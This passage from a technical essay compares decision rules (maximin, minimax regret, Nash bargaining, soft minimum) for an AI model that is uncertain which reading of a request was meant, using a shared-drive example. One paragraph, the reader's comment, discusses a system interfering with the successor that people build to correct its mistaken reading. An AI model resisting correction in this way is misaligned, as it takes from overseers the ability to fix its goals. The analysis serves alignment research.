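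Maximin also ignores credences, so the fourth reading would still stop the assistant at a credence of one in ten thousand. Chu and Halpern's *Great Expectations. Part II* classes maximin among the rules that need no representation of beliefs, which is an advantage when nobody can say how probable the readings are. But under maximin, an agent with good evidence about what someone meant can use that evidence only to remove readings from the list. The designer then has to choose a cutoff, and a tiny difference in credence around it can determine whether a reading counts fully or not at all.

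A reader of Taylor's post raised two more problems in the comments. One was that a reading whose scores are far below the others could take up all of the system's effort. Taylor replied that setting every reading to zero at the status quo mostly prevents this, but that a reading whose score is hard to raise would still receive more resources. Suppose an hour of work can add 10 to the score under one reading or 0.1 to the score under another. Given 100 hours, a maximin agent spends about 1 on the first reading and 99 on the second, so each scores about 9.9. If it spent all 100 hours on the first reading, that reading would score 1,000.

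The reader suggested a rule that starts close to linear and approaches maximin as the system's resources grow, and another commenter wondered whether a soft minimum might be useful. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a soft minimum for training language models on human feedback. Applied to readings, the formula is −β log Σ pᵢ exp(−vᵢ/β). It approaches the credence-weighted average when β is large and the minimum when β is small, so credences affect the result except in the limit as β approaches zero. In the shared-drive example, it ranks deletion first at β = 10, folders at β = 1 and labels at β = 0.3.

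The reader also worried about a mistaken reading. If the system predicts that people will notice the mistake and build a successor without that reading, it has an incentive to prevent or alter the successor. Taylor replied that the status quo already includes people building the successor. Interference would therefore score below zero on the successor's values, so maximin rules it out if those values are in V. This seems right for that case, but people often discover a mistake by thinking of a reading that nobody had listed, and then the system has no reason to leave the correction alone.

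### Lava and pots of gold

An early experiment shows both the protection and the drawback of worst-case planning. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it on Alice's robot in a grid world called Lavaland. The robot could infer which reward functions were probable by treating the one Alice had written as a batch of demonstrations of good behaviour on the training map. A larger batch represented a more competent designer. The robot then sampled reward functions from the inferred distribution and looked for the path with the best worst-case reward across the sample. The rewards for lava varied widely among the sampled functions, and some penalised it heavily.

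The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, and the researchers measured the fraction of runs in which the robot touched any lava. In two simple versions, the robot had direct indicators of the terrain. One could mislead the robot, because lava resembled the target on one sensor and grass on the other. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than a robot that optimized the written reward literally.

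Two harder versions gave the robot only 50 numbers describing each square, with no indicator for lava. When Alice's reward was a formula fitted directly to those numbers, the results were much the same as before. When her reward relied on a classifier built only for grass, dirt and target, every method did worse, because the classifier could label lava as the target. The grids were small and the reward functions simple, so the results give little evidence of how often the method would work elsewhere.

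The robot can look for the worst reward function once for the whole path, or separately at every step:

- whole path: max over paths of min_w Σₜ w·φ(sₜ)
- each step: max over paths of Σₜ min_w w·φ(sₜ)

Here w is a sampled list of weights and φ(sₜ) describes the square at step t. Suppose a path crosses squares A and B. One reward function gives A −3 and B +2, and the other gives A +2 and B −3. The path totals −1 under both functions, but the step-by-step minimum scores it at −6, although neither function gives that total. If a detour scores −2 under both functions, the robot takes the direct path under the whole-path rule and the detour under the step-by-step rule.

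Even so, the step-by-step version was substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this was because they worked from a sample of reward functions. Taking one minimum per path requires a single sampled function to contain the worst case for every terrain type, whereas taking one per step lets those worst cases come from different functions in the sample. If so, the extra caution made up for imperfect inference. The robot's behaviour also depended on which outcome had a value of zero.

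Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would also avoid good surprises, "like a giant pot of gold". Training provides no more evidence about gold than about lava, so the sample may well contain a reward function that penalises gold, and taking the minimum discards all the functions that reward it.

### Minimax regret

Maximin compares what options achieve under their worst readings and ignores how much any option could have achieved there. Minimax regret, another worst-case rule, takes this into account. An option's regret under a reading is its shortfall from the best available option under that reading, and the rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regan and Boutilier apply it to planning with imprecise reward functions in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). They credit the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who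 suggested it in 1954 without endorsing it.

On the shared drive, the best gains are 10 for space, 6 for finding files and 2 for the complete record. An option's regret under each reading is the best gain minus the option's own gain.

| Option | Free up space | Easy to find | Complete record | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: delete old files | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| F: folders, delete duplicates | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
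| L: label files only | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 2 | 10 |

Under minimax regret, deletion and folders tie for first, and labels, which maximin favours, come third. If the assistant can use lotteries, its best policy is to delete with probability 5/11 and sort into folders with probability 6/11, which reduces the largest expected regret to about 3.27. This lottery has an expected loss of 1.27 under the complete-record reading, so minimax regret doesn't provide Taylor's guarantee. It guarantees instead that if the largest regret is δ, no other policy would have done better by more than δ, whichever reading in the set is intended. A designer who wants both guarantees could first exclude every option with a loss under some reading and then minimise regret. Without lotteries, the assistant would then sort the files into folders.

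Minimizing regret doesn't particularly favor inaction. It also doesn't depend on the baseline, because adding a constant to a reading shifts the value of every option equally, including the best one. If no option makes a difference under some reading, all regrets under that reading are zero and it has no influence, whereas under maximin the same reading would keep every option's worst case at zero or below.

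But minimising the largest regret can make the choice depend on options the agent would never take. Suppose the assistant can't delete old files. Folders then have a largest regret of 1 and labels 3, so it chooses folders. Now add the option of moving everything to a locked archive, with gains of −5, −5 and 10. The archive's largest regret is 11, so the assistant won't choose it. Adding it, however, raises the largest regret to 9 for folders and 8 for labels, so the assistant switches to labels. Maximin would favour labels with or without the archive.

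Regan and Boutilier compared maximin with minimax regret on 20 randomly generated planning problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. Their program asked whether a particular reward was above some level, and recomputed its policy after each answer. The minimax regret policies came much closer to the true optimum than the maximin policies. With the better of two ways of choosing questions, the minimax regret program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. That version also had better worst-case values than the maximin versions, except at the start, because it asked more useful questions. Part of its advantage came from the questions rather than the choice of policy. Minimax regret took much longer to compute than maximin.

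Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret to stop a trained agent from learning the wrong goal. In their version, an adversary looks for training mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the mouse runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary picks mazes with the cheese somewhere else. They prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret is also within ε of optimal on any mix of mazes from the same space. Maximising expected value on a fixed mix has no such guarantee when mazes with displaced cheese are rare. Maximin can also fail if some mazes offer little reward whatever the mouse does, because its adversary can keep choosing those mazes and the mouse learns nothing from them.

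In their experiments, ordinary training on the corner task produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes had displaced cheese, while all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. These methods were less reliable when the adversary had to estimate the best possible result from experience, and in a harder task with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training. These results assume that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes, because the adversary tests whether the mouse has learned the goal the designer wrote down and can't reveal a mistake in that goal.

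## What if the readings bargain with one another?

The expected value rule, maximin and minimax regret all need a common scale for the readings, which may not exist. A buyer and a seller also share no unit for how much each wants a deal, but they still agree on prices. Nash's theory of bargaining selects an agreement without such a unit, which is its main attraction for choosing among readings.

### Why a product?

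In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considers two people who could both gain from cooperating in more than one way. Each has a utility function and ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The zero and unit of such a function are arbitrary, so Nash sets each person's zero at the outcome without cooperation and leaves the unit open. Every possible deal is then a point on a graph, with one person's utility on each axis. The two people can agree to pick between any two deals by lottery, so the set of points is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

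In modern terms, Nash places four conditions on the solution:

- Scale invariance: changing the unit of either person's utility doesn't change the deal.
- Pareto optimality: no other available deal is a Pareto improvement on it. (Nash's own version excludes only deals that both people could improve on.)
- Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the set of points unchanged, both get the same utility.
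- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some of the deals they wouldn't have chosen become unavailable, they still choose the same one.

Only one rule satisfies all four, and it picks the deal with the largest product of utilities. The proof is short. Take that deal and choose the units so that it is worth 1 to each person. No available deal can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. Suppose one did, with utilities 1 + a and 1 + b, where a + b is positive. A lottery with a small probability t of this deal, and otherwise the original one, would have the product

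(1 + ta)(1 + tb) = 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab,

which is above 1 if t is small enough. But 1 was supposed to be the largest product. So the whole set lies on or below the line where the utilities add up to 2, and a large enough square with one side on that line, symmetric between the two people, encloses it. If every point in the square were available, Pareto optimality and symmetry would select (1, 1). The actual set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by the last condition (1, 1) is the solution there too.

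In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at only 1. If Bill kept it, the total gain would rise from 17 to 18, but the gains would be 14 and 4, and their product would fall to 56. Comparing products, unlike comparing totals, doesn't require treating Bill's units and Jack's as equal. If someone doubled all of Jack's numbers, every product would double and the same trade would win.

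Rival theories of bargaining often keep the other conditions and replace the last one. A party's claim might reasonably depend on the most it could have hoped for, even if it was never likely to get that much. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, prove that a different set of four axioms also has a unique solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Suppose an assistant divides 100 hours between two readings, and each hour is worth 1 under the reading it serves. Both solutions split the time equally. Now suppose that hours beyond the fiftieth are useless under the second reading. Nash's solution is still 50 and 50, since that division remains available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about 67 and 33, which gives each reading two thirds of its maximum. Like minimax regret, it depends on options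 that the agent doesn't take.

### Credences as bargaining weights

Nash's symmetry condition expresses equal bargaining skill. Readings have no skill, but they have credences, and a reading with a credence of 0.5 should presumably count for more than one with 0.1. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar proposal for moral theories, in which each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the bargaining precise by using the credences as exponents in the Nash product.

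Each exponent in the weighted product is a reading's share of the delegates. Suppose the readings of the shared-drive request send ten delegates, five for freeing up space, four for making files easy to find and one for keeping a complete record. If every delegate has an equal say, the product is g₁⁵ × g₂⁴ × g₃. Its tenth root is the weighted product, g₁^0.5 × g₂^0.4 × g₃^0.1, which ranks the options in the same order. Splitting a reading into identical copies changes nothing, because the copies divide the same delegates between them.

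The logarithm of the weighted product, Σ pᵢ log gᵢ(a), is the expected logarithm of the gain across readings. Each gain gᵢ(a) is already an average over what might happen if the agent takes option a. The rule therefore averages gains over outcomes but logarithms of gains over readings, so it is averse to risk about which reading is right and indifferent to risk about what will happen.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with two equally likely states of the world and two equally credible moral theories. Option A is worth 2 in the first state and 1 in the second according to one theory, and the reverse according to the other. Option B is worth 2 in both states according to one theory and 1 in both according to the other. Both options have an expected value of 1.5. With a baseline of zero, the Nash product is 1.5 for A and about 1.41 for B, so the rule ranks A higher. Yet either option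 has an even chance of being worth only 1 according to the true theory, so it is hard to see what the agent gains by preferring A.

### A small chance of deletion

Nash's argument assumes lotteries are available, but the original comparison for the shared drive left them out. Without lotteries, the Nash product favours sorting files into folders (F) and rules out deleting old files (D), because deletion has a gain of −4 under the complete-record reading. With lotteries, the assistant can choose D with probability q and F otherwise. The expected gains are then 4 + 6q for space, 6 − q for finding files and 1 − 5q for the record. All three are non-negative when q is at most 0.2, so the rule allows those lotteries.

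The product is largest when q is about 0.043. The expected gains are then about 4.26, 5.96 and 0.78, and the product rises from 4.10 to 4.11. Adding labels or inaction to the mixture doesn't raise the product further. So the Nash choice changes from F alone to a mixture of F and D, with about a 4% chance of D.

The improvement is tiny, but the ban on deletion is much weaker than it looked, because it applies only to the average result under each reading. If the assistant used this lottery on 1,000 similar drives, it would delete the old files on about 43 of them. A person who wanted a complete record and lost those files would get no benefit from the other 957 drives. The chance of deletion rises toward a limit of 20% as the probability of the complete-record reading approaches zero.

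A designer could require every option in a lottery to be at least as good as the baseline under every reading. Only folders, labels and inaction would pass, and the Nash choice would again be F. The remaining set of lotteries would still be convex, so Nash's argument would still apply. The designer would have to add this requirement separately, though, because the four conditions don't imply it.

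### Compromise, and the size of the decision

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's first example of a compromise has three options, worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) under two moral theories, with the baseline at zero for both. The middle option is not the best under either theory, but it is nearly as good as the best under each. The Nash product selects it whenever the credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

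If the two theories share a scale, the expected value rule selects the compromise over the same range of credences as the Nash product does. Maximin selects it at any credence. The rules give different results when the credences are less even. At a credence of 0.8 in the first theory, the expected value rule picks that theory's favourite, while the Nash product picks a lottery with a one-third chance of the favourite and a two-thirds chance of the compromise. If the first theory's values are multiplied by ten, the expected value rule switches from the compromise to that theory's favourite at equal credences, but the Nash choice stays the same.

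Another of their examples poses a bigger problem for the Nash product. Jenny has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. She has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction and giving it to local homeless people. Each cell of the table lists the value under the utilitarian theory first, then the value under the common-sense one.

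| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny takes the two choices together, the Nash product is largest when she lets two die and gives to reduce extinction risk. She then follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory. If she takes the choices separately, each has only two options, which the theories rank in opposite orders. Suppose the baseline is the worse option under each theory, and let q be the chance of the option that ranks higher under the first theory. The gains are then proportional to q and 1 − q, and q^p(1 − q)^(1−p) is largest at q = p. Jenny should therefore toss a fair coin for each choice. All four combinations become equally likely, for an average of 0 under both theories, compared with 9 under both if she takes the choices together.

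The expected value rule reaches the 9, 9 cell whether it takes the two issues together or one at a time, as long as the theories share a scale and each treats the issues as separate. An assistant that used the Nash product to tidy a drive one folder at a time would have Jenny's problem. Deleting a folder of videos might save a lot of space and hardly damage the record, while deleting a folder of contracts might save little space and damage the record badly. The assistant would delete the videos and keep the contracts if it considered both folders at once, but it might toss a coin for each if it considered them one by one.

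The difficulty is most obvious when there is only one decision with two options. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, imagines someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. The Nash solution is to eat meat with 90% probability, however serious the wrong would be. High stakes can affect the Nash product only by comparison with other options that the same theory ranks, and this case has no other options.

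Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the only non-arbitrary choice would be the largest possible bundle of decisions, which is too large for anyone to work with. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans it is able to decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, so she should treat them as one choice, but she can't decide on a plan for the rest of her life. This handles Jenny's case well but has an odd consequence for software. An assistant with more computing power can decide on larger plans, so two assistants with the same readings and credences might treat the same folder differently.

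### Splitting a budget or tossing a coin

In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, James has a fixed sum to give away and can't decide between a charity that fights poverty and one that helps animals. Each dollar a charity receives does as much good as the last. Under the expected value rule, James gives everything to one charity, unless the two are tied. Many people in his position feel strongly drawn to splitting the money, and maximising the Nash product does split it. If the baseline is each theory's worst allocation, each charity's share equals James's credence in the theory that favours it.

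But the Nash product is just as high if James tosses a weighted coin and gives the whole sum to the winner. If his credence in the poverty theory is 0.6, a 60% chance of the entire budget has the same expected value under that theory as 60% of the budget for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin. If they are right, the Nash product supports splitting, but not for the reason these people have. Greaves adds that people feel the same pull towards splitting when they are unsure only about facts, such as which charity is better run, and the Nash product doesn't support splitting in those cases.

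One possible defence is that if thousands of donors each tossed a coin, their combined donations would be split anyway. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this solves a coordination problem among donors, and that a rule for moral uncertainty should first make sense for a single person.

Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a way to avoid randomising. The agent works out the lottery that bargaining would lead to and takes its most probable option. For the shared drive, this means sorting into folders (F), which has a probability of about 96%. They leave open whether this is better than randomising. In one of their cases, someone has 10% credence in a theory on which it is right to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers. One of the three finds a 10% chance of pushing him plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

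### Expected value with adjusted scales

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt care most about how bargaining compares with a version of the expected value rule that also needs no common unit. This version rescales each theory's values so that their spread across the options, measured for instance by standard deviation, is the same under every theory, and then averages them.

This version can be sensitive to options that nobody would take. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah must choose among four grant applications and is unsure between a theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The first three applications are worth (10, 10), (20, 0) and (15, 9) under the two theories. The fourth, which would inject rats with random chemicals, is worth (−50, 0). With equal credences and the theories scaled to equal standard deviations, the third application wins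 if the rat experiment isn't on the list. Adding the experiment increases the spread under the first theory so much that the differences between the other three under that theory hardly count, and the first application wins. Under the Nash product, the third wins either way if the baseline is funding nothing, valued at zero. The averaging rule can avoid the problem by measuring the spread only among options that no other option or lottery improves on, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this comparison roughly a draw.

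In their 2019 working paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the expected value rule, largely because of how bargaining treats coin flips and because its answers depend on how one bundles decisions. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question which is better. One reason to accept this softer verdict, mentioned by Kaczmarek and colleagues, is that averaging with adjusted scales also gives different answers for large and small bundles. If the readings of a request share a scale, however, the plain expected value rule has neither problem.

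Greaves also points out that if some theory is indifferent among all options, every gain under it is zero, and so is every product. For the assistant, even a 1% credence that the request was only a test message would make all its options tie. The obvious fix is to leave such readings out, which seems harmless because they rank all options equally.

### Can an agent give up independence?

The Nash product violates the Independence axiom of expected utility theory, as the example of the IT department's queue showed. Any rule that ranks a lottery strictly above each of the options in it violates this axiom. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this as an objection in itself, because every real alternative to expected value gives up some axiom.

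The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant goes further and defends violating Independence. He calls choosing by the expected logarithm "geometric rationality", since the weighted product of several numbers is their geometric mean. The "VNM" in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, after whom the axioms of expected utility theory are often named. Garrabrant illustrates his reasons with Alice and Bob, a married couple choosing a city to live in for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston.

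Suppose Atlanta is worth 4 to Alice and 2 to Bob, and Boston is worth 2 to Alice and 5 to Bob. Leaving aside lotteries between the two cities, they choose Boston, because its product of gains is 10 and Atlanta's is 8. Now add an even chance of a job offer in California, which they would accept and which is worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob. With Boston as the fallback, their expected gains are 2 and 7.5, and the product is 15. With Atlanta as the fallback, their expected gains are 3 and 6, and the product is 18. The chance of California therefore changes their choice between the other two cities, which violates Independence. But the change looks fair, because Bob already has a good chance of getting his favourite.

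One could answer that "Atlanta after Bob lost the chance of California" is a different outcome from "Atlanta", and that a utility function for the couple could score the two differently. Expected utility theory would then permit their plan. The example has a bigger weakness when applied to readings, because it appeals to fairness between Alice and Bob, and readings have no claim to fair treatment.

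Garrabrant's argument about scales transfers better. It concerns someone choosing for a group without knowing which member they will turn out to be. Averaging over the members requires a probability of being each person and a unit for each person's utility. Maximising the utility of the worst-off member requires a zero point and a unit for each person. Garrabrant thinks there is some hope of finding the probabilities and the zero points, but has no proposal for the units. If the probabilities and zero points are given, lotteries are allowed and everyone can gain at once, then some choice of units makes both rules accept the same option, the Nash solution.

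In the shared drive example, we can divide the gains under each reading by the expected gain from the lottery between folders (F) and deletion (D), so that the lottery is worth 1 under every reading. The credence-weighted average is then 1.00 for deletion, 1.00 for folders and 0.69 for labels, so no option beats the lottery's average of 1. No option beats the lottery's worst case either, because an option worth more than 1 under every reading would have an average above 1. This is an elegant way to set the units when there is no other way. But the units come from the solution itself and change with the list of options, so they don't measure how much space is worth compared with a complete record.

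*Money-Pump Arguments* also gives a practical argument for Independence as a requirement of rationality. It describes an agent that violates the axiom and makes a series of trades, each of which it prefers, that leave it worse off for certain. The assistant could make such trades. It slightly prefers the lottery to sorting into folders, so it should be willing to pay a very small fee for the draw. If the draw comes out as folders and the assistant applies its rule afresh, it prefers a new lottery and pays again. The same happens if the draw comes out as deletion, so the assistant could keep paying without ever touching a file.

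An assistant that chooses its whole plan once and keeps to it avoids this. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that an agent can drop the axiom without becoming irrational or exploitable, and points to work on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned anything more. Software can make this kind of commitment more easily than people can, but the assistant may then have to delete files against its current ranking, as in the queue example.

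### What people choose

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what seems reasonable in an example. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested such intuitions on a larger scale. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. Each proposal helped three groups of equal size by different amounts, for example by lowering the cost of a medical visit or adding years of life. Participants chose the proposal they thought was the "best compromise".

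In the main set of scenarios, each group gained 1, 51 or 101 units. One proposal might give the three groups 1, 101 and 101 units, while another gives them 51 each. The first has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201. The researchers used 18 scenarios in which the two rules disagreed, and ran four versions of the study with 102 participants in each. One version showed only the numbers. The others added a chart whose areas corresponded to the sums, a chart whose volumes corresponded to the products, or both.

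| Response | With charts (three versions) | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the option with the largest product | 145 to 165 of 216 | 116 of 216 |
| Chose the option with the largest sum | 24 to 38 of 216 | 37 of 216 |

Between 67% and 76% of responses favoured the Nash product when participants saw a chart, and 54% did without one. Random guessing would give 33%. Seeing only the chart designed to represent sums didn't push people towards sums. The result also held against maximin and against a rule that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the sum.

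The numbers-only version is the least reliable. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses picked it, so many participants were probably struggling with the arithmetic. The wording may matter too, since people asked to choose the best compromise might reject a proposal that leaves one group with almost nothing, even if they would vote for it as the best policy. The rules also disagreed in only 0.8% of the possible scenarios in the main set and about 17% of scenarios with random values from 1 to 101.

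Moore and colleagues studied groups of people, all of whom live with the result. If the three groups were instead three equally likely readings of one person's request, a proposal worth 1, 101 and 101 would give that person a two-in-three chance of 101 and a one-in-three chance of 1. The person might well prefer that gamble to a guaranteed 51. The researchers suggest that their method could also be used to study how one person decides between conflicting moral theories, which would be much closer to the assistant's problem.

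## Can a cautious rule still accept improvements that no reading opposes?

Suppose the assistant can label the files on the shared drive and also build a good search index without using extra resources. Under the three readings (free up space, easy to find, complete record), labels alone (L) have gains of 2, 3 and 2, and labels with the index (L+) have gains of 2, 8 and 2. The index helps a lot under the "easy to find" reading and does no harm under the others. But the worst case is 2 with or without the index, so an assistant that follows maximin is indifferent and may well leave it out.

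The other two rules favour the index. The expected value rises from 2.4 to 4.4, because an extra gain of 5 at a credence of 0.4 adds 2. The expected value rule accepts any Pareto improvement, as long as the agent gives some credence to a reading that benefits. The Nash product rises from about 2.35 to 3.48, because the factor for finding files rises from 3^0.4 to 8^0.4.

Harsanyi's theorem uses a strong Pareto condition, which covers improvements like the index. A weaker version requires an option to rank higher only if it is better under every reading. Maximin satisfies the weak condition, since raising every value also raises the lowest, but it violates the strong one. It never ranks a Pareto improvement lower, so if the list of options is finite, at least one of its top choices is Pareto optimal, but it gives the assistant no reason to pick that one over the others. Minimax regret also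 doesn't favor L+ over L, because both fall 8 short of the best option for freeing up space.

Maximin produces these ties whenever the agent can't further improve the outcome under the worst reading. It then gives the agent no reason to improve outcomes under the other readings, even when doing so would take little effort.

The Nash product has a similar gap when no option improves on doing nothing under one of the readings. Greaves's example was a theory that is indifferent among all options, but a reading that doing nothing already satisfies causes the same problem. Suppose the person may have wanted the files left exactly as they are. Labels would cause a loss under that reading, so the Nash rule excludes them. An index in a separate document changes no file, so its gain under that reading is zero. That makes its product zero, the same as for doing nothing, even if the index makes files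 much easier to find. Dropping the reading would allow labels again. A better fix is to keep excluding any option that causes a loss under at least one reading, but take the product only over readings under which some permitted option brings a gain. The assistant then builds the separate index.

### Breaking the tie

Leximin, the most direct repair for maximin, compares the lowest values first, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. From lowest to highest, the values are 2, 2, 3 for L and 2, 2, 8 for L+, so leximin favours L+. Leximin satisfies the strong Pareto condition, but it still ignores credences, and its ranking can depend on how the readings are divided. Suppose one option is worth 1 under reading A and 3 under reading B, while another is worth 3 under A and 1 under B. Leximin ranks them equally. Splitting A into two identical copies changes the sorted values to 1,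 1, 3 and 1, 3, 3, so leximin then favours the second option, while maximin still ranks them equally.

Another fix is to add a small multiple, ε, of the expected value to the worst-case score. L then scores 2 + 2.4ε and L+ scores 2 + 4.4ε, so L+ scores higher for any positive ε. The added term has to cover every reading. Taylor's variant, which adds a single main goal, would leave L and L+ tied if that goal were freeing up space, because both are worth 2 on that reading. ε also has to be small, because deletion scores highest once ε passes about 2.7.

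Any positive ε still lets the agent accept a slightly worse worst case in exchange for a higher average. A designer who doesn't want that can use the average only to break ties between options with the same worst case. Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, studied the same problem in robust optimization, where planners look for the decision that does best under the worst data in some set. Several decisions may share the best worst case, and the standard method can return one that does needlessly badly in other scenarios.

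*A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) explains a two-step repair. The planner first finds the best achievable worst case, then keeps that value as a requirement while optimising for a scenario in the interior of the set of scenarios, such as the one they expect.

For readings, an interior scenario is an average that gives some weight to every reading, and the assistant's own credences can serve as the weights. Suppose the second step picked an option x, and some option y were a Pareto improvement on x. The worst case of y would be no lower, so y would meet the requirement too. Its average would be higher, because every reading has positive weight, so the second step would not have picked x. If all the weight were on the reading about freeing up space, this proof would fail, and L and L+ would tie again.

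Iancu and Trichakis tried the method on portfolio, inventory and project-management problems, and it improved results outside the worst case without making the worst case worse. *Pareto Efficiency in Nonlinear Robust Optimization* extends the idea to problems where the payoff is linear in the uncertain quantities but not in the decision. Choosing among readings fits this description, because an option's average score across the readings is linear in the credences. When part of a plan is decided later, the method can need more than one extra scenario. *Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (2019) uses two in turn, one that favours many small doses and one that favours a few large ones.

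### Between the average and the minimum

Tie-breaking has no effect when the worst cases differ even slightly, so an option with gains of 1.9, 100 and 1.9 would still lose to L+. To accept a slightly worse worst case for a much larger gain under one reading, an agent needs a rule between the average and the minimum.

Power means are one family of such rules. They score an option by

(Σ pᵢ gᵢ^r)^(1/r).

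At r = 1 the power mean is the expected gain. As r approaches zero it becomes the Nash product, and as r falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. The Nash product is therefore one point on a scale that runs from expected value to maximin. In the shared-drive example, sorting into folders (F) beats labels until r falls to about −2.7. Power means don't generally work with negative gains, and for r at or below zero they share the Nash product's problem with gains of zero. Changing the units of a single reading can alter the ranking unless r = 0.

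Conditional value at risk is the average score over the worst part of the probability distribution, for example the worst half. If the assistant deletes old files (D), the worst half consists of the complete-record and easy-to-find readings, which average (0.1 × (−4) + 0.4 × 5) / 0.5 = 3.2. Folders score 3.4, so they win. But L and L+ both score 2, because the index improves only the better part of the distribution. This rule can therefore miss Pareto improvements, just as maximin does.

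The soft minimum avoids this problem. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives it by imagining an adversary who replaces the agent's credences p with other credences q, to make an option look as bad as possible. The adversary pays for moving away from p. The price is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is zero when q = p and grows as they move apart. The option's score is

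min over q of Σ qᵢvᵢ + β Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

At the minimum, moving a little credence from one reading to another can't lower the total. This means that vᵢ + β log(qᵢ/pᵢ) must have the same value, c, for every reading, so

qᵢ = pᵢ exp((c − vᵢ)/β).

The adversary's credences must add up to one, which gives

c = −β log Σ pᵢ exp(−vᵢ/β).

The score is the average of vᵢ + β log(qᵢ/pᵢ) under q. That quantity equals c for every reading, so the score is also c, which is the soft minimum.

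The parameter β sets the size of the penalty for shifting credence. For deletion, the adversary raises the credence in the complete-record reading from 0.1 to only about 0.26 at β = 10, but to more than 0.999 at β = 1. At β = 1, deletion then has an average value of about −4.0, and adding the penalty of about 2.3 gives a score of −1.7. The table compares the options under several of these rules.

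| Rule | D: delete old files | F: folders, delete duplicates | L: labels | L+: labels and index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft minimum, β = 10 | 5.52 | 4.38 | 2.39 | 3.99 |
| Soft minimum, β = 1 | −1.70 | 3.06 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| Soft minimum, β = 0.2 | −3.54 | 1.46 | 2.101 | 2.102 |
| Average of the worst half | 3.2 | 3.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average minus half the variance | −2.42 | 3.38 | 2.28 | 0.08 |

As β falls, the soft minimum's choice among the original three options again moves from deletion to folders to labels. The soft minimum ranks L+ above L at every positive β, because raising an option's value under any reading with positive credence lowers the sum inside the logarithm and so raises the soft minimum.

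When β is small, though, the preference for the index is very weak. A small improvement under one reading raises the score in proportion to the adversary's credence in that reading. For L at β = 0.2, the adversary's credence in the easy-to-find reading is only about 0.004, compared with the assistant's 0.4, and including the index adds less than 0.001 to the score. If the index took up enough space to lower the gain under the first reading by 0.01, the assistant would leave it out.

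The last row of the table shows a common shortcut, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. *A Unifying Lens* shows that this is what remains of the soft minimum if one writes it as a series,

average − variance/(2β) + further terms,

and drops the further terms. The shortcut is exact when the values follow a normal distribution. Otherwise, as the paper warns, the score can fall below the lowest value in the set. It does so for L+, which scores 0.08 although no reading values it below 2. The index makes the values more unequal, and the penalty for that outweighs the benefit. Maximin is merely indifferent to this Pareto improvement, but the variance penalty counts against it.

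Early experiments with curved functions of this kind had mixed results. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) tested them on agents in four small grid worlds in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*. Each agent had a performance objective and an alignment objective, which penalised side effects such as broken bottles. One of the functions, 1 − exp(−x) summed over the objectives, gives the same ranking as a soft minimum with equal weights and β = 1. The most successful function used that curve for losses and the logarithm of x + 1 for gains. They compared this function with a thresholded version of leximin, which first brings the alignment objective up to a set level and then maximises performance.

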